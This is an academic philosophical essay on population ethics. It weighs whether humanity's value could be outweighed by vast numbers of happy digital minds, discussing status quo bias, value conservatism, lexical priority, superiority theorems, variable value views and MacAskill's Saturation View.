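A definition can't settle whether the successors would have what made humanity valuable. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick asks what humanity's survival consists in but gives no positive answer. There may not be a definite one. In the same interview, Mogensen describes someone who sees blurry shapes on a distant mountainside every morning and thinks "It's one of those again". The shapes have always been deer, but one day a robot deer walks past. There may be no answer to whether the robot is "one of those", because the observer never decided what the phrase covered. Mogensen's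 example concerns our concepts of conscious states, but the concept of humanity could be unsettled in the same way. People have never had to decide whether they valued a species or a kind of mind, because they have only met the two together.

Digital minds could probably have the capacities that are said to make humanity valuable. Hans Jonas thought that humans give morality a foothold in the physical world because, as far as we know, only we can take responsibility for our actions. If digital minds can do so too, they also give morality a foothold. Arguments from the benefits of human life have a similar weakness. Richard Kraut held that we should perpetuate humanity so that future people can enjoy those benefits. Lavazza and Vilaça report Timothy Murphy's objection that this could justify ending human life as we know it, if our descendants could enjoy greater goods by moving away from human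 nature.

Cohen's view holds up better here, because a perfect copy of a painting is still not the painting. If people value humanity as a particular thing with a particular history, another civilisation with the same virtues would not replace it, though it might continue it. An emulation that remembers a human childhood has a much stronger claim to continue human history than an AI that engineers designed to produce pleasure efficiently. The best candidates for continuing humanity may not be the most efficient producers of welfare, so someone who accepts emulations as heirs could still object to the population that would maximise total welfare.

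### Status quo bias

A preference for what already exists may be just status quo bias. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for this in 2006. If people think it would be bad to increase something, such as human intelligence, the test is to ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think both changes would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is best.

Bostrom and Ord also proposed a double reversal test. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and doctors prevent this with a permanent gene therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, and the therapy leaves everyone more intelligent than before. People who oppose enhancement should then want to undo the therapy. If they don't, their original opposition was probably due to status quo bias.

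The simple test doesn't fit replacement well, since there can't be fewer than zero digital minds. But we can reverse the history. Suppose a digital civilisation has flourished for a million years, and someone proposes to let it die out and use its resources for humans, who have never existed there and would have far less welfare in total. If a human world is better than a digital one because of the value of human nature, replacing the digital minds looks like an improvement. I suspect few people who oppose replacing humans would support this replacement.

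Cohen could consistently oppose both replacing humanity with a digital civilisation and the reverse, because his bias favours whatever valuable thing already exists. But then his reason to keep humanity has nothing to do with human nature in particular, and it would also protect a digital civilisation that already existed.

Nebel, in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, denies that status quo bias is always irrational. He begins with Coca-Cola's 1985 decision to replace its classic formula with New Coke. If rational preferences depend only on a person's own attitudes, he argues, it is hard to see what is wrong with preferring the old drink because it is the existing one. If rational preferences must instead reflect what is really valuable, the bias may still be rational, provided that existing valuable things deserve special treatment, which Cohen's critics dispute.

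Love seems to support Cohen, since most parents wouldn't want to swap their children for others they would get on with even better. A critic can accept this but reply that it reflects personal attachment, and that Cohen is wrong to extend it to things we have no personal connection to. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) defends status quo bias differently, arguing that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. This is weak support here, because an inclination can help people survive without being a reliable guide to what is valuable.

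In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations of why we should preserve an existing thing when we could replace it with something at least as good. These explanations have different implications for humanity.

According to existential conservatism, we have reason to preserve a valuable thing because it exists. This favours humanity now, but it would favour digital minds equally once they existed. Attitudinal conservatism bases the reason on people valuing the thing, so the reason to preserve humanity might lapse if the last generations stopped caring about it. Nebel finds problems with both and prefers object-affecting conservatism, which resembles person-affecting views but applies to things as well as people. On this view, destroying a valuable thing is bad for that thing, while nothing loses out if its replacement never exists. Humanity therefore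 has a claim against replacement that merely possible digital minds lack. This requires that something can be bad for humanity as a whole, not only for individual humans.

### How much the value weighs

None of these accounts includes a weight for humanity's existence. Something can have final value but only a little of it. A painting may be valuable for its own sake, but hardly anyone would let a thousand people die to save it. The welfare of digital minds would have final value too. Frick gives a reason to think that *H* is greater than zero, but the swamping argument already includes that assumption.

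Cohen says we should refuse to replace a valuable thing with a more valuable one, but only up to a point, and he admits that conservatives give up value to keep valuable things. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, likewise describes value conservatism as a reason to preserve things when the replacement would be "(somewhat)" more valuable.

Suppose a conservative will give up an existing thing only for something more than *k* times as valuable. Cohen gives no such number, but the swamping argument works for any finite *k*. The digital welfare in the running example is worth 100,000 times as much as *H*, so a conservative with a *k* of 1,000 would accept humanity's replacement. One with a *k* of a million would refuse to replace humanity with 10^20 digital lives but would accept 10^22.

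There are good reasons to limit the bias towards existing valuable things. A conservative who would never give up such a thing for any gain could not demolish a handsome old building to make room for a hospital. She would also have no way to choose when she could save only one of two valuable things. She could make an exception for humanity, but she would need a reason that applies to humanity and not to buildings, and the bias towards existing things does not provide one.

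Quigley's explanation of the bias makes it easier to outweigh. He argues that we become attached to things that are part of our lives, and that because severing these attachments is painful, we have a reason to favour those things over things nobody is attached to. But the pain of losing humanity is again limited by the number of humans who feel it, and there might be little pain if the last generations welcomed their successors.

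A defender of humanity could object to the whole calculation. On Frick's account, the right response to humanity's value is to preserve it, so perhaps we misunderstand that value when we treat it as an amount to add to a total. We don't ask how many delightful strangers would make up for the loss of a friend. The objection is fair about how people value things, but it doesn't tell us what to do when preserving humanity would mean giving up a great deal of something else. It may also concern what we should do more than which future is better. Bernard Williams and Nicholas Agar, who defend our loyalty to a human point of view, can oppose replacing humanity out of that loyalty without ranking the two futures. Ranking the human future higher regardless of the number of digital minds requires a stronger claim about *H* than Frick, Cohen or Scheffler makes.

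## Giving human nature lexical priority

One way to make the stronger claim is to give human nature lexical priority over welfare. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letters and use the second letters only to break ties. A defender of human nature who ranks two futures this way first asks whether humanity survives in each, and compares their welfare only if it survives in both or in neither. Replacement is then worse however many digital minds there are. This contradicts the first assumption of the swamping argument, that some number of digital lives adds up to as much value as human nature has.

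### Higher goods from Mill to Griffin

Philosophers who thought that some goods outrank any amount of others were mostly comparing goods within a human life. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) trace the idea at least to the 18th-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who thought that a short exercise of virtue was incomparably more valuable than the most lasting sensual pleasure.

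John Stuart Mill gave the idea its best-known form in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He held that the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments are better in kind than those of mere sensation. In his view, one pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both would not give it up for any quantity of the other that their nature is capable of. He thought few people would agree to become a lower animal in return for a full allowance of its pleasures.

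But Mill's judges only have to consider as much of the lower pleasure as one individual could enjoy. Someone can refuse to become a pig without having any view about whether one Socrates is better than 10^20 contented pigs, and the swamping argument relies on comparisons of that kind.

W. D. Ross went further in 1930, arguing that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue, because virtue begins at a point on the scale of value that pleasure never reaches. (He later decided that the two are not on the same scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.) Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross’s Theories of the Right and the Good*, finds neither of Ross's two arguments persuasive. The first is that we often feel a duty to become better people but rarely, if ever, a duty to get pleasure for ourselves. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that virtue is infinitely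 better. The second is that if pleasure could outweigh vice, a sufficiently intense pleasure in cruelty would be good on the whole. Skelton replies that some slightly malicious pleasures, such as laughing at a friend's minor mishap, may well be good on the whole, and that Ross could avoid the worse cases by limiting how valuable pleasure can be.

James Griffin separated two ideas that earlier writers had treated as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that one value "trumps" another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. There is a "discontinuity" if enough of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. Griffin's example of a discontinuity is fifty years of life with satisfying relationships, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile, great beauty and real accomplishment. He found it plausible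 that this is worth more than any number of years with just enough simple pleasure to make them worth living. He also suggested, more tentatively, that a certain number of people living at a high level might be better than a far larger number whose lives are just worth living.

### Strong and weak superiority

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call Griffin's two relations strong and weak superiority:

- *A* is **strongly superior** to *B* if any amount of *A* is better than any amount of *B*.
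- *A* is **weakly superior** to *B* if some amount of *A* is better than any amount of *B*.

Neither relation holds between most everyday goods. Someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen would presumably choose Copenhagen if the trip there were long enough.

If human nature comes in amounts, such as numbers of flourishing human lives, its defender needs to claim only that it is weakly superior to digital welfare and that the human future could contain enough of it to outrank any amount of digital welfare. Strong superiority would make one human life better than 10^20 equally happy digital lives, which is hard to believe and more than the case against replacement requires. But if outranking any amount of digital welfare took 10^30 human lives and there will only ever be a trillion, human nature could be weakly superior and replacing humanity could still be an improvement.

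The distinction disappears if what matters is whether humanity exists. We can then describe each future with two numbers, the first being 1 if humanity exists and 0 if it doesn't, and the second being total welfare. A human future with a trillion happy lives is (1, 10^12), and the digital future in the running example is (0, 10^20). The human future is better because 1 is greater than 0, and this would be true even if the digital future's welfare were 10^100. But a future of (1, 10^20), in which humanity survives alongside the digital minds, is better than either. So this ranking gives no reason to avoid creating digital minds, provided that humanity survives.

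Lexical priority differs from infinite value because the two-place ranking still uses welfare to decide between two worlds that both contain humanity. If humanity's existence had infinite value, adding any finite amount of welfare would leave the total unchanged, so a world where humans flourish would be no better than one where they are wretched. However, the two-place ranking places a wretched humanity above any number of blissful digital minds, which few people would accept. A defender could fix this by writing 1 only when humans live reasonably well, much as Griffin's fifty years had to be good ones.

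### From a human to a digital mind in a thousand steps

The best-known objection to such rankings is the spectrum argument, which connects the superior thing to the inferior one by many small changes. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a theorem that makes the objection exact. They assume that any two things are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that more of a good thing is always better. Then:

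*If the first item in a finite sequence is weakly superior to the last, some item in the sequence is weakly superior to the very next one.*

To prove this, suppose that some number of *A*s is better than any number of *C*s, and let *B* be anything in between. Either those *A*s are also better than any number of *B*s, or some number of *B*s is at least as good as them. In the first case, *A* is weakly superior to *B*. In the second, that number of *B*s must also be better than any number of *C*s, so *B* is weakly superior to *C*. If there are more items between *A* and *C*, repeating this step eventually finds two neighbours where the first is weakly superior to the second.

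Suppose that surgeons replace a woman's neurons, a tenth of one percent at a time, with electronic parts that do the same work. After a thousand operations, her mind runs entirely on computer hardware. She is still conscious, has kept her memories and friends, and is as happy as she was before. Whether this could happen is disputed, but the case for replacement already assumes that minds on computer hardware can have lives as good as ours.

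If enough biological human lives are better than any number of digital ones, the theorem implies a break somewhere along this sequence. If the break came at the 413th operation, some number of people with 41.2 percent of their neurons replaced would be better than any number with 41.3 percent replaced, even though the second group live equally well. In most spectrum arguments, each step makes life a little worse, as when Mozart is gradually replaced by Muzak. Here, nothing the woman cares about has to get worse, so the break is harder to explain.

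How drastic the break is depends on how value adds up. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three types of object, worth 5, 3 and 2, where each further object of the same type adds half as much value as the one before. Any number of the third type is worth less than 4 in total, so a single object of the first type is strongly superior to the third type. But three of the second type are worth 5.25, more than one of the first, and three of the third are worth 3.5, more than one of the second, so no type is strongly superior to the next. There is still a weaker break, since two of the first type are worth 7.5 and no number of the second can reach 6. This break could be much slighter. If the total value of the first type approached 100 and that of the second approached 99.9, enough of the first would still be better than any number of the second.

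This is why Arrhenius and Rabinowicz concluded in *Millian superiorities* (2005) that breaks are unavoidable but less drastic than other philosophers had suggested. They think we can either give up superiority or accept that something can be weakly superior to a thing that is only slightly worse. They find the first option more attractive for pleasures of slightly different intensity, and the second for theories on which a good life contains several kinds of good.

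The second response would help a defender of human nature only if each additional life adds less value than the last, and someone who believes that already has a different answer to the swamping argument. Suppose instead that replacing part of a population with something at least as good never makes the whole worse, as is true when we simply add up the value of lives. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call a principle of this kind Independence, and it implies that anything weakly superior is also strongly superior. One person with 41.2 percent of her neurons replaced would then be better than any number of people with 41.3 percent replaced.

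### Living with a break

A defender could accept the break. Griffin thought we might stop the slide from excellent lives to drab ones at the point where people can no longer appreciate beauty, form deep loving relationships or accomplish anything beyond staying alive. That is a sensible place to stop because something important has been lost. The sequence of operations has no such point, since the woman can do all these things throughout. The defender would have to say that the material itself matters, and that a tenth of one percent of it can matter more than any number of lives. Suppose the 413th operation treats early dementia. On this view, the patient would leave hospital remembering more than when she arrived, but her life would have a lower order of value.

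Another reply is that the break seems absurd only because its position is vague. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, compares spectrum arguments to the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. In a long sequence from excellent lives to mediocre ones, no small change seems to make an excellent life stop being excellent, yet the mediocre lives at the end are not excellent. Whatever solves the puzzle for heaps should solve it here. Nebel adds that vague distinctions matter greatly in ordinary morality. For example, it may be wrong to kill one innocent person for their organs to save two others but obligatory to do so to save a million, and it can be vague whether someone consented freely.

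The total view has a similar problem. Nebel imagines a sequence of lives from excellent to horrible in which each contains a nanosecond less of mild pleasure than the one before. At some point a life worth living is followed by one that is not. Any number of lives of the first kind is then better than any number of the second, even though the two lives differ by only a nanosecond of mild pleasure. Thornley argues more generally, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, that views on which quantity can always make up for quality face a dilemma like the one lexical views face. If he is right, spectrum arguments give us little reason to prefer the total view.

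Vagueness explains why nobody can find the break, but we still need a reason to think there is one. We already care whether a life is excellent or consent was free, so it isn't surprising that something important depends on a vague boundary in those cases. But a critic of human priority disputes that it matters how much of a brain is biological.

The most promising reply is to give the priority to humanity's existence rather than to each human life. People with electronic neurons would then count for as much as anyone else, and no operation would lower the value of a patient's life. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because it concerns goods that a world can have more of, and on this view there is only one humanity. Humanity's existence is more like an attribute of a world, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report that most of their results extend to attributes, but those attributes come in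 degrees.

There is still a break, however, and no theorem is needed to show it. Suppose everyone on Earth has the thousand operations over several centuries. If humanity exists at the start and not at the end, it stopped existing at some operation, and no amount of welfare could make up for that operation. This break is easier to accept than one between individual lives, because languages and nations also end without a definite last day, and people still regard their loss as important.

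A defender might also deny that humanity ends in this case. The people at the end remember being born, and they raised their children in the same cities, so a view like Cohen's could count them as the same humanity. The sequence would then have no break, but the priority would protect a population consisting only of digital minds.

### Nebel's lexical totalism

Nebel also sets out a precise theory in which some kinds of welfare outrank others. He begins with the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart's 1927 comparison of two lives. One lasts a million years and is full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure. The other is like an oyster's, with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. Nebel, like many people, finds this repugnant, but he doubts that the explanation is that later pleasures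 add less. An oyster doesn't get bored, so the second half of its life could be as good for it as the first.

He explains this by giving each life two welfare scores, *i* for the important goods and *t* for the trivial ones, and adding up each score separately across a population. If lives barely worth living contain only trivial goods, their total for *i* is zero however many there are. Someone can then hold that more welfare is always better, as the total view does, without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

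The simplest rule would compare *i* first and use *t* only to break ties. Nebel rejects it because it makes one excellent life better than any number of mediocre ones. He would prefer weak superiority, but that is hard to combine with adding up the value of lives. Suppose a million mediocre lives are at least as good as one excellent life. If the value that lives contribute does not depend on who else exists, two million mediocre lives are at least as good as two excellent ones, and 10^16 are at least as good as ten billion. So ten billion excellent lives cannot be better than any number of mediocre lives unless one excellent life is also better than any number of them.

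Nebel escapes by allowing some populations to be incommensurable. His rule uses two thresholds, Δ for important goods and δ for trivial ones. Population *X* is at least as good as population *Y* exactly when one of these conditions holds:

1. *i*<sub>X</sub> − *i*<sub>Y</sub> > Δ.
2. *i*<sub>X</sub> ≥ *i*<sub>Y</sub> and *t*<sub>X</sub> ≥ *t*<sub>Y</sub>.
3. *i*<sub>X</sub> ≥ *i*<sub>Y</sub> and (*i*<sub>X</sub> − *i*<sub>Y</sub>)/(*t*<sub>Y</sub> − *t*<sub>X</sub>) > Δ/δ, where *Y* has more of the trivial goods.

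For example, let Δ be 10 and δ be 1,000. If *X* is ahead by 12 on important goods, it is better no matter how far behind it is on trivial ones. If it is ahead by 5 on important goods and behind by 400 on trivial ones, it is still better, since 5/400 is more than 10/1,000. If it is ahead by 5 and behind by 600, neither population is better, and they are not equally good.

A defender of human nature could borrow this rule by counting distinctively human value under *i* and digital welfare under *t*. A flourishing human future would be ahead by more than Δ, and so better than any number of digital lives. A future with only a few surviving humans might not be better, but it could not be worse. Nebel proves that if some number of excellent lives is not worse than any number of mediocre ones, then neither is a single excellent life. On the borrowed version, a world with one happy human would be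 no worse than a world with 10^20 flourishing digital minds, which is only slightly more moderate than saying that it would be better.

Nebel has since come to doubt that incommensurability is possible. Without it, his theory would again imply that one excellent life is better than any number of mediocre ones. He also regards uncertainty as the most serious problem for lexical views.

### Goods that digital minds could have

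Nebel's candidates for the important goods include virtue, knowledge, friendship, autonomy and meaning, much like the goods that Mill, Ross and Griffin ranked highest. He does not put human lives in one category and digital lives in the other, and Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds might surpass humans in at least virtue, knowledge and friendship.

Lexical priority would strengthen the case for replacement if the digital future contained more of the superior good. Suppose virtue is strongly superior to pleasure and the digital future contains more virtue. Then the digital future is better, and no amount of human happiness could change that. On the total view, humans might have outweighed a small digital population by being happier.

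Mill's test could have the same effect. He thought the pig disagrees with Socrates only because it knows just its own side of the question. Humans, too, know only their own kind of existence. An emulation that remembers a human life would know both kinds, and if most emulations preferred their new existence, Mill's test would favour it. One reply comes from Mill himself, who warned that people easily lose the capacity for higher feelings and then settle for lower pleasures because those are all they can still enjoy. The emulations might have lost that capacity too, and it isn't clear who could tell whether they had.

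So the defender needs a further premise on which only humans can have the superior good. One option is to deny that digital minds can really know or love anything, perhaps because they are not conscious. If that is true, the digital future would be less good than the argument supposed, and the defender would hardly need lexical priority. Another option is to say that the superior good is specifically human love. The defender must then explain why a human's love outranks any amount of equally deep love between other beings. Claims of this kind have a bad history. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz mention that Hastings Rashdall's early statement of superiority, from 1907, came with "a racist twist".

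The premise with the best chance of justifying lexical priority is Cohen's, that humanity is a particular thing with its own past, and new minds cannot have that past however virtuous they are. But a painting has a unique past too, and that doesn't give it lexical priority over welfare.

### Any amount of suffering

The second number in the two-place ranking includes suffering as well as happiness. Suppose humanity can survive only by running machines in which 10^20 digital minds live in agony, and the alternative is a painless extinction that leaves no minds at all. Survival is (1, −10^20) and extinction is (0, 0), so survival ranks higher. Hardly anyone would accept this, even among people who would refuse to let humanity die out for the sake of 10^20 happy minds.

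Ross's view has a similar implication, since he also ranked virtue above avoiding any amount of pain. Skelton objects that someone could reasonably tell a lie to get medicine that would prevent a serious illness, even if lying made them a very slightly worse person. Even Mill allowed that extremely unhappy people might trade their situation for almost any other.

Skelton points to a possible middle position in the work of G. E. Moore, who thought that pain is far worse than pleasure is good. Someone who agrees could hold that virtue always outweighs pleasure but does not always outweigh pain. A defender of human nature could likewise hold that its value always outweighs the pleasure of digital minds but does not always outweigh their pain. Lexical priority allows this view. Knutsson distinguishes priority between goods, priority between bads, and priority of bads over goods, and a person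 can accept one without the others.

However, this combination is hard to reconcile with the view that enough digital happiness could make up for any amount of digital suffering. Let *S* be an amount of digital suffering so great that it would be better for humanity not to exist than to exist alongside it. Suppose that some amount of digital happiness, *P*, could make up for *S*, so that a world with both *P* and *S* is at least as good as an empty one. The empty world is better than a world with humanity and *S*, so a world with *P* and *S* is also better than a world with humanity and *S*. The suffering is the same in both, so if we can ignore what two worlds have in common, *P* is better than humanity's existence. This contradicts the defender's claim that no amount of digital happiness is better than humanity's existence.

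The defender can avoid the contradiction by saying that no amount of happiness could make up for *S*. The resulting view is consistent: preventing enough suffering takes priority over humanity's existence, which takes priority over happiness. But it gives up the natural thought that very many wonderful lives can make up for some terrible ones. Baker argues against lexical views in general on the grounds that good and bad lives seem to outweigh one another. The defender also has to hope that the human future will not contain as much suffering as *S*. If it did, humanity's existence could not make up for that suffering, and human happiness would probably not help, since it counts for so little beside either.

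The other option is to say that we can't ignore what the two worlds have in common. Moore thought that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, so humanity's survival might be worth much less when it depends on torture. This is plausible if humans cause the suffering or profit from it, but much less so if the suffering happens elsewhere for reasons unrelated to us, and ending it would take the resources humanity needs to survive.

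## Limits on how much value digital welfare can add

Under lexical priority, no amount of digital welfare can outweigh human nature. A less drastic response keeps *H* finite but rejects the assumption that the total value of digital welfare can grow without limit.

### Shrinking value and a ceiling

This response can fail even if each extra life adds less value than the last. Suppose that *n* happy digital lives are together worth √*n*. Then 10^20 of them are worth only 10^10, far less than the 10^15 assumed for *H*. But 10^30 lives would equal *H*, and any more would exceed it, so the square root only raises the number needed.

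A logarithm grows more slowly. If the first life is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, the total value of *n* lives grows roughly like the natural logarithm of *n*, with no ceiling. The first 10^20 lives are together worth about 47, and reaching 10^15 would take a number of lives with more than 400 trillion digits. No physical universe we know of could hold that many, so in practice this rule prevents digital welfare from outweighing human nature as well as a ceiling would. But it also makes the second happy life half as valuable as the first, which is hard to believe. If value instead follows 10^14 × ln(1 + *n*/10^14), each early life is worth almost 1, and 10^20 lives are together worth about 1.4 × 10^15, which is more than *H*.

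One formula with a true ceiling *C* is

*v*(*n*) = *Cn*/(*n* + *C*).

Early lives again count almost in full, *C* lives are worth half of *C*, and no number of lives is worth as much as *C*. If *C* is 10^12, then 10^20 lives are worth just under a thousandth of *H*, and so are 10^100. If *C* is 10^16, however, 10^20 lives are worth almost ten times *H*. A defender of human nature therefore needs reasons to think both that there is a ceiling and that it is low enough.

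It also matters whether the ceiling applies to human value, digital welfare, or both. Many people who value humanity's existence think this value doesn't double when the population does. If human value levels off and digital welfare doesn't, a large enough amount of digital welfare outweighs human value, so a ceiling on human value alone would strengthen the case for replacement.

A ceiling on all welfare, human and digital together, would greatly reduce the *H* needed to make the human future better. If *C* is 10^12, a trillion happy human lives already reach half the ceiling, so the digital future could be ahead by at most 5 × 10^11 in welfare. Any *H* larger than that would make the human future better. On the total view, *H* would have to be almost 10^20.

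### Hurka's variable value view

The best-known theory of this kind is the variable value view, which Hurka (1983) proposed in *Value and population size* as a compromise between the total and average views. Hurka thought that an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many. Sider (1991) explains in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* that Hurka compared people to an endangered species, whose last few members we go to great lengths to save just because there are so few of them.

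Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, give a version that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng made precise in 1986:

*V* = *f*(*n*) × average welfare.

If *f*(*n*) is *n*, this is the total view, and if *f* is constant, it is the average view. On Hurka's view, *f* rises almost like *n* at first and then flattens out. The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion exactly when *f* has an upper bound.

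If *f* has the form above with *C* = 10^10, a trillion happy people are worth 9.9 × 10^9, and 10^20 equally happy digital minds are worth about 10^10, only 1 percent more. On the total view, the digital future would be a hundred million times better. But even with this *f*, the digital future is about a hundred times better if each digital life is a hundred times as good as a happy human life. Hurka's view limits how much value greater numbers can add but not how much better lives can add, and the case for replacement relies on both.

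This helps someone who adds a separate *H* of 10^15, because the average digital life would have to be about 100,000 times as good as a happy human one to outweigh it. Without *H*, the theory doesn't protect humans, and their existence may even lower the total value. If ten billion humans with a welfare of 1 each are added to a world of 10^20 digital minds with a welfare of 100 each, *f* hardly changes because the population is already so large. But the average falls by about a hundred-millionth, so *V* falls by about 99. The theory therefore implies that the world would be better without the humans, even though their lives are happy and they harm nobody.

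Adding one digital mind with a miserable life (welfare −1) would lower the average far less than adding the ten billion happy humans, so on this theory adding the miserable mind would be better. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Bossert and colleagues prove that it follows from a broad class of variable value theories that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, given a mild condition on how inequality within a small group matters as the population around it grows.

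Sider describes a theory that avoids this first problem with adding happy people. It ranks people from happiest to least happy and divides each successive person's welfare by a higher power of some number *r* greater than 1, with a separate ranking for lives not worth living. Adding a happy life then always makes the world better. If *r* is 1.01, the total value of any number of lives at a welfare of 100 stays below 10,100. But the happiest individuals come first, so in a world with 10^20 super-beneficiaries, human happiness would count for practically nothing. Sider doesn't endorse the theory, partly because of its extreme implications for distributive justice.

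Another option is to value humans as a separate population, as with endangered species. The value of saving a panda depends on the number of pandas, not the total number of animals. If the same is true of humans, adding digital minds doesn't reduce the value of human lives, and losing humanity means losing all the value of the human population. But each kind of digital mind could then count as a separate population too. A million kinds would have a million separate limits on the value they could add, and Hurka's theory has no rule for where one kind ends and the next begins.

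### The monoculture problem

The philosopher William MacAskill published a draft of *The Saturation View* at the research organisation Forethought in April 2026, after developing the idea with Christian Tarsney. The draft replaces separate populations with a continuous map of kinds of experience. It starts by comparing two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people live very good lives that differ greatly from one another. In Homogeneity, the same number of people exist, but each is an exact copy of the happiest person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better.

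Two widely accepted principles imply the opposite. Under the Pareto principle, if two worlds contain the same individuals, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare. If everyone in Variety were raised to the welfare level of its happiest member, without their lives becoming any more alike, the resulting world would be better than Variety by Pareto. That world would have the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity it would be exactly as good as Homogeneity, and Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

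Digital minds could make this a practical choice. Designers could search for the mind that produces the most welfare from a given amount of hardware, then run as many copies as possible. The total view and most of its rivals imply that they should. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

He admits that variety is often merely useful, and that people unsure of what is valuable have reason to pursue a range of things, but he doesn't think these points fully explain the preference for Variety. He argues, for example, that few people would choose to relive their best possible moment for ever, even if it never became boring, and that the original *David* was worth more than any replica.

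### How the Saturation View measures a world

The theory assigns value to experiences by default, though it could be applied to whole lives. Each experience has a welfare level and a type. The type depends on what the experience is like, for instance whether it is joy or awe, how complex it is, and whether it is visual or auditory. Similar types lie close together on a landscape.

A happy experience adds intensity at its own point on the landscape and at nearby points, in proportion to its welfare. Let *I*⁺(*s*) be the total positive intensity at point *s*. A function *φ* turns this into illumination, rising steeply at first and then levelling off below 1. Each point also has a cap, *c*(*s*), which is the most value available there. Suffering has its own intensity, *I*⁻(*s*), and goes through the same process. The value of a world is the positive illumination across the whole landscape minus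 the negative:

*V* = ∫ *c*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*) − ∫ *c*(*s*) *φ*(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*).

Here *μ* measures the size of each region. If the caps add up to a finite amount, *V* has an upper limit. Each type of experience covers only part of the landscape, so endless copies of one experience can't come close to that limit.

The draft illustrates the idea with a three-by-three grid. A happy experience in any cell but the central one spreads its welfare evenly over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. Each cell has a cap of 1, and *φ*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1).

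Suppose identical digital minds produce 54 units of welfare, all of the type in the middle of the top row. Six cells then each have an intensity of 9 and an illumination of 0.9, for a total value of 5.4. Ten times as much of the same welfare raises the total only to about 5.93, and no amount can raise it to 6.

If the original 54 units are divided between the middle of the top row and the middle of the bottom row, each cell in those rows receives an intensity of 4.5, and each cell in the middle row receives 9 because both types reach it. The world's value is then about 7.6, more than any monoculture could achieve. If somebody also suffers in one corner, with 6 units of negative welfare, four cells each have a negative intensity of 1.5 and a negative illumination of 0.6, so the world's value falls by 2.4, to about 5.2.

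In the full theory, each experience covers only a tiny part of the landscape, so a good future needs an enormous variety of experiences. But MacAskill's *The Saturation View*, a set of replies to commenters from May 2026, emphasises that a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first. Changing a trivial detail of a life, such as the colour of a background object, doesn't make it a new kind of life.

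MacAskill also assumes that barely good experiences, however varied, can light only a limited part of the landscape. Without this assumption, a large enough variety of them could outweigh better experiences, and the Repugnant Conclusion could return.

### What would go dark without humans

MacAskill doesn't apply the theory to the replacement of humanity, but it could favour the human future over the most efficient digital one. Suppose the full range of human experience could light a thousandth of the landscape by value, and a single type could light a millionth. A saturated human region would then be worth up to a thousand times as much as any number of copies of one blissful digital mind.

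A varied digital population would do much better. If digital minds could have experiences that no human brain can produce, they might cover a tenth of the landscape, a hundred times the human maximum. Losing human experience would leave only a very small region empty. In the May replies, MacAskill says that a future of joyful and highly diverse human-inspired lives, with no AI or alien-like forms of life, might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. On this theory, the best future would probably still contain humanlike experiences.

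Human types of experience could also occur without humans. The theory in the draft protects types of experience, whoever has them, and defines those types by what an experience is like. An emulation that remembers falling in love on a wet evening in Glasgow could therefore have the same type of experience as the person it copies. The theory also counts past experiences, so more than a hundred billion human lives have already realized some of the human types, and extinction wouldn't undo that.

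A defender of humanity could make biology part of an experience's type. This would have one advantage over lexical priority when surgeons gradually replace the woman's neurons. Each operation would move her a thousandth of the distance across the landscape, so none would make a drastic difference. But her experiences would change type even though they felt exactly the same to her. The defender would also need to explain why the biological region is large enough to matter.

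How quickly the landscape saturates matters just as much. MacAskill prefers a theory on which value adds up almost normally until there are huge numbers of similar experiences. In his example, it takes 10^36 replicas to get halfway to the limit. If each of the 10^20 digital minds in the running example had a billion experiences, there would be 10^29 experiences, a ten-millionth of that number. Even if they were all of one type, their value would add up almost as it does on the total view, and would easily exceed an *H* of 10^15 happy lives. Faster saturation would protect humanity more, but the theory would then depart from ordinary ways of counting welfare even in much smaller populations.

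### Lives that nobody in the choice can affect

An axiology is separable if adding the same unaffected lives to two options never changes which option is better. The total view is separable, but variable value views and the Saturation View are not. *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, James Hudson's 1987 reply to Hurka, argues that Hurka's compromise is no improvement on the average and total views. In Sider's version of the argument, someone creates a happy hermit who never meets anybody. On the average view, this makes the world better if the ancient Egyptians were miserable and worse if there were enough very happy ones. Hurka's view has the same problem.

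*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* argues that theories are open to objections like this to the extent that they are not separable. The Saturation View is less exposed, because distant lives affect the value our own population adds only if their experiences are similar enough to ours. Otherwise, the value of the two populations together is the sum of their separate values. Forethought's draft also suggests that if perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new.

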